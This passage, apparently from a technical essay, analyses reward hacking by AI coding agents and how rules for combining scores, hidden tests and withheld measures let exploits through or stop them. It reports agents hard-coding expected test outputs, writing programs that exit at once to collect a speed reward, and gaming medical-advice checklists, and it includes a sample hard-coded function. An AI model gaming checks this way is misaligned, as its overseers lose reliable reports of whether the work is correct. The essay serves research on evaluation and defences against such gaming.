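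*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking on similar kernel tasks declined across a series of agents. The agents came from repeated rewrites of the software around the model, which were selected by a numerical grade on other tasks. The paper doesn't identify which rewrites caused the decline, but the result suggests that selecting for a score doesn't always make agents more prone to gaming.

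In the newer benchmark in *SpecBench*, agents write 30 larger programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores was larger for weaker models, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

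In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, stronger models generally cheated more. Its tasks have no honest solution, so a stronger model can use its ability only to cheat, whereas on a solvable task it can also use that ability to write a program that works.

Most failures in *SpecBench* weren't deliberate exploits. A typical database program handled each type of query correctly but failed when one query combined several. In one extreme case, though, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search discarded that version because its visible score was lower.

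With more realistic visible tests added, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database task but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better tests help when a model can already write the right program but lacks feedback about what is wrong.

### Checks that are harder to game

Hidden tests make it hard to fit code to particular expected values. But agents in ImpossibleBench also solved fewer ordinary SWE-bench tasks when they couldn't see the tests. Hiding the test code isn't enough if an agent can keep asking for the results, as the unused Angular libraries show. It is safer to use one set of tests during the work and keep another for a single final check. Kadam did this and found correctness losses that a public-test gate had missed. Someone has to write the second set and keep it out of training data.

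Differential testing, the method behind EvalPlus, runs two programs on many inputs and compares the results. When a model writes new code from a description, there is no second program to compare with. But refactoring usually starts from a working program, and so does decompilation, where the original can still run. The original supplies the right answer for any input, so nobody has to write expected values by hand.

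The main expense is running the programs. If a mistake affects a share q of all inputs, N random inputs will miss it with probability

(1 − q)ᴺ

A mistake that affects 1% of inputs has a 90% chance of being missed by ten randomly chosen tests, and about a 0.05% chance with 764. A mistake that affects one input in 10,000 still has a 93% chance of being missed by 764 tests. Liu and colleagues reduced their suite to an average of 16 tests per task with similar effectiveness, by choosing tests that together covered the same code and caught the same known errors. The smaller suite saves time, but it is easier to game if the model can see the tests, because there are fewer cases to fit.

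EvalPlus discards inputs that a task doesn't allow, because the reference solution may behave unpredictably on them. For the parcel function, that could exclude a weight of −3 kilograms, which would reveal a missing weight check. A system that rewrites existing code should keep such inputs when the original deliberately raises an error on them, and check that the new version raises it too.

Equivalence checking tries to prove that two programs give the same result for every possible input. A sound proof would rule out both special treatment of the tested inputs and rare mistakes, whereas comparing control-flow graphs only shows that two programs have a similar structure. But such proofs are difficult and often require a lot of computation. Even D-LiFT's checks, which fall short of a full proof, didn't always finish, and Liu and colleagues considered a general verifier for arbitrary programming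 tasks infeasible.

For new code, a model can write a proof along with the program and have a proof checker verify it. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as free of false acceptances, so the limit on sampling doesn't apply, and the system can try again after each rejection. But the proof covers only what somebody has specified. For example, a parcel-pricing function that always returns 1 satisfies a specification that requires only a positive price.

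Differential testing and equivalence checking also treat the original program's behaviour as correct, even where it has bugs. That suits a refactoring tool, which shouldn't change what a program does. But a security fix has to change the program's behaviour on some inputs, so someone must first decide which differences to allow.

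## How the rule for combining scores changes what can be gamed

Even with a reliable correctness check, whoever builds the system still has to choose a rule for combining its result with the quality scores, and different rules let different kinds of bad code score well.

Take three programs that price parcels. The honest one passes its tests, and three quality measures rate it 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. The empty one fails every test but gets 1 on all three measures, because it contains nothing to criticise. The third works only for the weights 1, 3 and 6, which are the ones in the visible tests:

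```python
def price(weight):
    return {1: 4, 3: 7, 6: 12}[weight]
```

This hard-coded program passes those tests and scores 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90 for quality. All of these scores are hypothetical, and the calculations based on them don't come from a study.

### Four rules and three programs

A weighted sum gives the tests a weight w and the average quality score the remaining 1 − w. A gate multiplies the average quality score by 1 if the program passes its tests and by 0 if it fails. The minimum rule uses only the lowest of the four scores. The last rule sets a threshold for each score and accepts any program that meets them all.

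| Rule | Honest | Empty | Hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, no tests | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Gate × average quality | 0.75 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Thresholds: all tests, 0.70 for quality | accepted | rejected | accepted |

An average of the quality metrics alone ranks the empty program above the honest one. In a weighted sum where correctness has weight w, the honest program scores 0.75 + 0.25w and the empty one scores 1 − w, so the empty program still scores higher whenever w is below 0.2.

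That limit assumes that an honest attempt always works. Suppose instead that a model's honest attempts pass all their tests with probability p and otherwise fail them all. If their average quality is q, honest attempts earn more on average than empty programs only when

w > (1 − q) / (1 − q + p)

With q at 0.75, the tests need a weight above 0.2 if every attempt succeeds, above 0.5 if a quarter do, and above 0.83 if one in twenty does. A weight that is high enough for a strong model or an easy task can therefore be too low for a weaker model or a harder task. A gate avoids this problem because an empty program scores zero, while an honest attempt scores pq on average, which is above zero if the model sometimes succeeds.

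The hard-coded program beats the honest one under every rule that ranks them, and the thresholds accept both. Hidden tests with different weights would reduce the hard-coded program's test score to zero, and the gate, the minimum and the thresholds would then reject it.

### Why a sum favours the easier reward

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. In their simplified setting, a model can try for an easy reward, which it always gets, or a hard one, which it sometimes misses, or neither. Under any combining rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives some credit for either one alone, an idealised version of GRPO ends with the model always trying for the easy reward, even if it started out preferring the hard one.

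The difference in reward can be small. In one example, either approach earns both rewards 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, the hard approach succeeds 90% of the time. Adding the rewards gives an average of 1.10 for the easy approach and 1.01 for the hard one. The model initially chooses the hard approach 45% of the time and the easy one 5% of the time, but training still reverses this preference. The minimum rule also treats both rewards alike, but the proof doesn't cover it because it gives no reward for one success alone.

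Li and colleagues found the same drift when they trained models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Some models learned to write programs that exit at once, which earned a reward for speed. Lowering the weight of the easy reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Normalising each reward separately didn't prevent the collapse either.

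One remedy is to give the easy reward only when the model has also earned the hard one. When the easy reward was for short answers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 58.1% of its problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the rewards were added together. Its answers were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. *ReCode* (2025) applies the same kind of rule to code, counting a score for the model's reasoning only if the program passes every test.

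*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much the combining rule matters when the measures stay the same. In the study, a language model graded medical advice against a checklist for each question. Training on a weighted sum of the checklist items raised the checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1. But the score on separate physician-written criteria, which training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model had learned to earn points for easy items, such as advice nobody asked for, and to obscure the important decision.

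Regrouping the same criteria, and counting each group only if all its criteria were met, recovered a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. The paper's full method also rewrites the groups and adds conditions that cancel a group's credit. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, which is clearly better than 26.0 but still far below the untrained model.

The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to name an item without analysing it, the weighted sum rose by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. A code score is easy to test in the same way, by deleting the weight check from the parcel function or adding a useless comment and seeing whether the score rises.

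### Applying this to the Quantitative Readability Score

The QRS is a gate times a weighted sum, so once a function passes the gate, a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. If Lexical Surprisal and Structural Simplicity are both perfect, reaching the threshold of 0.75 requires an Idiomatic Quality of only

(0.75 − 0.34 − 0.33) / 0.33 ≈ 0.24

A 40-line function with perfect scores for surprisal and simplicity could have 30 linter violations and still pass. Real functions don't get two perfect scores, but `buffer_overflow_safe_copy`, an example from Archibald and Thijssen, comes fairly close. It scores 0.89 for surprisal, 0.91 for simplicity and 0.88 for Idiomatic Quality, and they call it production quality. If its Idiomatic Quality fell to 0.45, or 22 violations in 40 lines, its QRS would still be just above 0.75.

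The nearly equal weights also don't always force an agent to improve two measures, although Archibald and Thijssen intended them to. If surprisal and simplicity already average about 0.63, raising Idiomatic Quality alone can be enough.

A separate threshold of 0.75 for each measure would prevent these trades, but it would also reject some faithful code. A 60-line function with a complexity of 10 and four levels of nesting has a Structural Simplicity of 0.54. If the original program was that complicated, an agent could pass only by making the function simpler than the original.

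No combination rule fixes a flaw inside one of the measures. Suppose that an agent pads the 40-line function with 10 violations from the first section to 80 lines by spreading its longer statements over several lines. This raises Idiomatic Quality from 0.75 to 0.875 but lowers Structural Simplicity by 0.04. If surprisal doesn't change, the QRS changes by

0.33 × 0.125 − 0.33 × 0.04 ≈ 0.03

which would lift a function from 0.73 to 0.76 and over the threshold. Line breaks don't change the compiled program, so the similarity gate has no effect on this trick.

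The padding would raise the combined score more under the minimum rule. If Idiomatic Quality was the lowest score and the other two stayed above 0.875, the combined score would rise by the full 0.125. Counting violations per statement instead of per line would prevent this gain under any of the rules.

### When another measure helps

Adding a measure to a composite helps most when it makes different mistakes from the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for this. If J scores have errors of equal size, with an average correlation of ρ between them, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this number of independent scores:

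J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Combining scores helps less when their errors are correlated. Three scores whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.5 independent scores, and ten are equivalent to only 1.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models used as judges, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

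For code, the most obvious shared source of error is length. The Maintainability Index combines three measures, but all three fall when someone deletes code, so none of them offsets the error in the others. Adding a fourth measure that favours short code wouldn't help.

The QRS is somewhat better in this respect, since padding raises one of its measures and lowers another. But an empty two-line function would score about 0.97 for simplicity and 1 for Idiomatic Quality, so the gate is needed to exclude such code. Tests complement length-sensitive measures well, because deleting necessary code raises the quality scores but makes the tests fail.

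Researchers have also found shared errors among reward models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained language models against groups of five reward models. Coste and colleagues had earlier found, using synthetic preference labels, that such groups effectively reduce gaming. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and got more mixed results. Groups did better than single reward models, particularly when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately.

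But sometimes all the scorers in a group gave higher scores to the same flaw. In one experiment, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of answers in the human preference data were lists. In another, summaries became twice as long. All the scorers scored these outputs higher, so neither averaging their scores nor looking for disagreement revealed the problem.

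Afrin and Shihab later tested six ways of using up to five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Depending on the rule, the selected answer was correct for 7.5% to 10.8% of the problems, although the 32 candidates included a correct answer for about 37%. No rule did clearly better than a plain average. Using the minimum score did about as well as the average, although it had done worse than other rules in most of the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so small differences between rules would have been hard to detect.

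These results are compatible with the case for gates. Averaging is a natural choice for reward models and judges because they all estimate the same quality. Tests and readability scores measure different things, and a high readability score doesn't make a program work.

### When a proxy reward can't be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising a proxy is certain to be safe. They call a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worse overall. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, since no change in which rooms are cleaned can then raise the proxy and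 lower the true reward.

This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a language model chooses its output with some randomness, and that makes safety much harder to achieve. Suppose that a model can write three programs:

| Program | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the programs correctly, but raising its average score can still lower true quality. A model that writes the good program 65% of the time and the bad one otherwise averages 0.65 on both the proxy and true quality. If training changes it to always write the mediocre program, the proxy rises to 0.8 while true quality falls to 0.5.

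Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model can vary its probabilities freely, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and those that rank all possible models exactly as the true reward does. A composite score is also a proxy, so no choice of weights makes it unhackable unless it meets one of these conditions.

Useful unhackable proxies can exist when there is only a finite set of behaviours to choose from, which is closer to picking the best of a fixed list of candidates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the theorem behind this result, which fails if there are only two behaviours. A proxy that distinguishes between two behaviours must rank them either correctly or backwards. The theorem also shows only that an unhackable proxy exists, not that a particular readability score is one.

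Skalse and colleagues consider their own definition arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to gaming. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which counts a proxy as hackable only if it correlates with the true reward at first and fully optimising it gives a worse result than the starting model. This is closer to what someone who uses a quality score wants to know.

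### Why optimisation first helps and then harms

Optimising a proxy often raises the true reward before lowering it, so a team that watches only the early results may conclude that the proxy is safe. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation for this pattern.

Suppose an agent has a budget of twelve edits. Giving a variable a clear name takes two edits, and adding a useless comment takes one. Readers benefit only from the names, but the proxy score rises by one point for each name or comment. If the agent starts by adding equal numbers of both, it uses up its budget on four names and four comments, which gives a proxy score of 8 and a true benefit of 4.

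From then on, the agent can raise its score only by replacing clear names with comments. Each clear name it gives up frees two edits, enough to add two comments, so the proxy rises by 1 and the true benefit falls by 1. The agent ends with twelve comments, no clear names and a proxy score of 12.

Karwowski and colleagues describe the same process for reinforcement learning in general. The possible behaviours form a shape with flat sides, and the proxy reward and the true reward each increase in a fixed direction across it. Far from the sides, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small artificial environments such as grids.

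Their remedy is to stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance becomes too small. If θ is the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, the limit is

sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

In the example, the proxy's reward vector is (1, 1). Its length is about 1.41 and its angle to the true reward is 45 degrees, so the limit is 1. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance at first, but by only 0.45 once the budget runs out. That is below the limit, so the rule stops the agent at four names and four comments, before any harm occurs.

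Stopping there gives up some of the true reward, because the agent could have used its whole budget on six clear names. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also depends on a good estimate of θ. If someone believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, the limit would be 0.37 and the agent would continue until no clear names were left.

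These distances would be difficult to measure for a large language model. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but accurate evaluation, such as expert judgment. A team that can afford such evaluations could also use them directly, and stop when the experts no longer see an improvement.

### The costs of stricter rules

A strict gate gives a model nothing to learn from until some of its programs pass. If 2% of its programs work and GRPO compares eight at a time, all eight fail in 85% of the groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups because every program gets the same reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports that a gate stopped one agent from gaming its rewards, and advises against adjusting weights to fix such problems. But it warns that the gate worked because the agent often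 earned partial credit. For harder tasks, it suggests first training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems.

The QRS gate of 0.1 is one form of partial credit, and the share of tests passed is another. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) finds that this share is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A parcel function that always returns 7 passes most of its tests if most of the test parcels weigh between 1 and 5 kilograms. A function that calculates every price correctly but returns it as text may fail every test, although it needs only a small fix.

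Requiring several quality criteria to hold at once causes the same difficulty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a formula in which the reward for improving one criterion is proportional to the probability that all the others hold. With five independent criteria, that probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, if each of the other four holds 30% of the time, and 66% if each holds 90% of the time. A model therefore gets almost no reward for its first improvements and a large reward for the last one.

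The minimum rule can stall progress in a different way, because only improvements to the lowest score count. If a function scores 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90, raising the 0.55 to 0.80 leaves the combined score at 0.50. A refactoring that raises both higher scores but temporarily lowers the lowest to 0.49 reduces the combined score. Archibald and Thijssen saw their agents get stuck when they rejected every change that lowered the overall QRS, and with a minimum they would probably reject more of the useful intermediate steps.

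Adding measures to a weighted sum gives the optimiser more to exploit. If each measure had an independent 10% chance of containing an easy trick, a composite of three would have a 27% chance of containing at least one, and a composite of ten would have a 65% chance. Each trick is worth less in a larger composite because its measure has a smaller weight, but an optimiser can combine several. If the rule takes the lowest score or sets a separate threshold for each measure, a trick in one measure doesn't help a program that fails another, so extra measures do less harm.

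### Keeping a measure out of the loop

As with the QRS, a rise in a composite score can't show whether the code improved or a model found a trick. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this for panels of judges. If every judge overrates commented code by 0.2, their scores are identical to those of accurate judges scoring code that really is 0.2 better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, because comparing the judges with each other gives the same result in both.

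A withheld measure provides evidence that a score is too high, because the withheld measure's errors did not affect which code was selected. Suppose that each score is true quality plus an error, and that quality and the errors of two measures are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the program that scores highest of 16 on the first measure scores about 2.5 above the mean on it, but its true quality is only about 1.25 above the mean. The second measure, which was withheld, also gives it about 1.25, which shows that the first score is too high.

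Choosing by the mean of both measures would give a better program, about 1.44 above average. But its score would be about 2.16, and the team couldn't use either measure to detect that a third of this was error. A team with two good measures therefore has to choose between getting slightly better code and knowing how good the code is.

The withheld measure's errors also have to differ from those of the first measure. If the two errors in this example had a correlation of 0.5, the second measure would score the program selected by the first at about 1.9, hiding half of the exaggeration. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found this effect in medical advice, where a judge from the same family as the one used in training showed a smaller loss than a judge from another family. The share of the physicians' criteria on which only the related judge passed the answer rose from about a quarter before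 training to nearly half afterwards.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found more gaming with an evaluator that hadn't been trained on the same preference data than with one that had. They describe an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate parts of their data, then used one to train a language model and the other to measure the result. The two scores diverged as training moved the language model further from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues think this experiment may have understated the gaming, because both reward models had the same pretraining data.

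If one language model already guides the work, a second is therefore a weak choice for a withheld measure of readability. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families and found a correlation between them of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, so at least one must have been a poor guide on the open-ended questions. They recommend checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a judge. For readability, this would mean having people rate a sample of the code or timing them while they change it.

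A measure also stops being independent once someone uses it to make choices. If a team trains twenty models and keeps the one with the best human ratings, it has selected partly for luck in those ratings, so it needs new raters or new code samples to find out how good the chosen model is.
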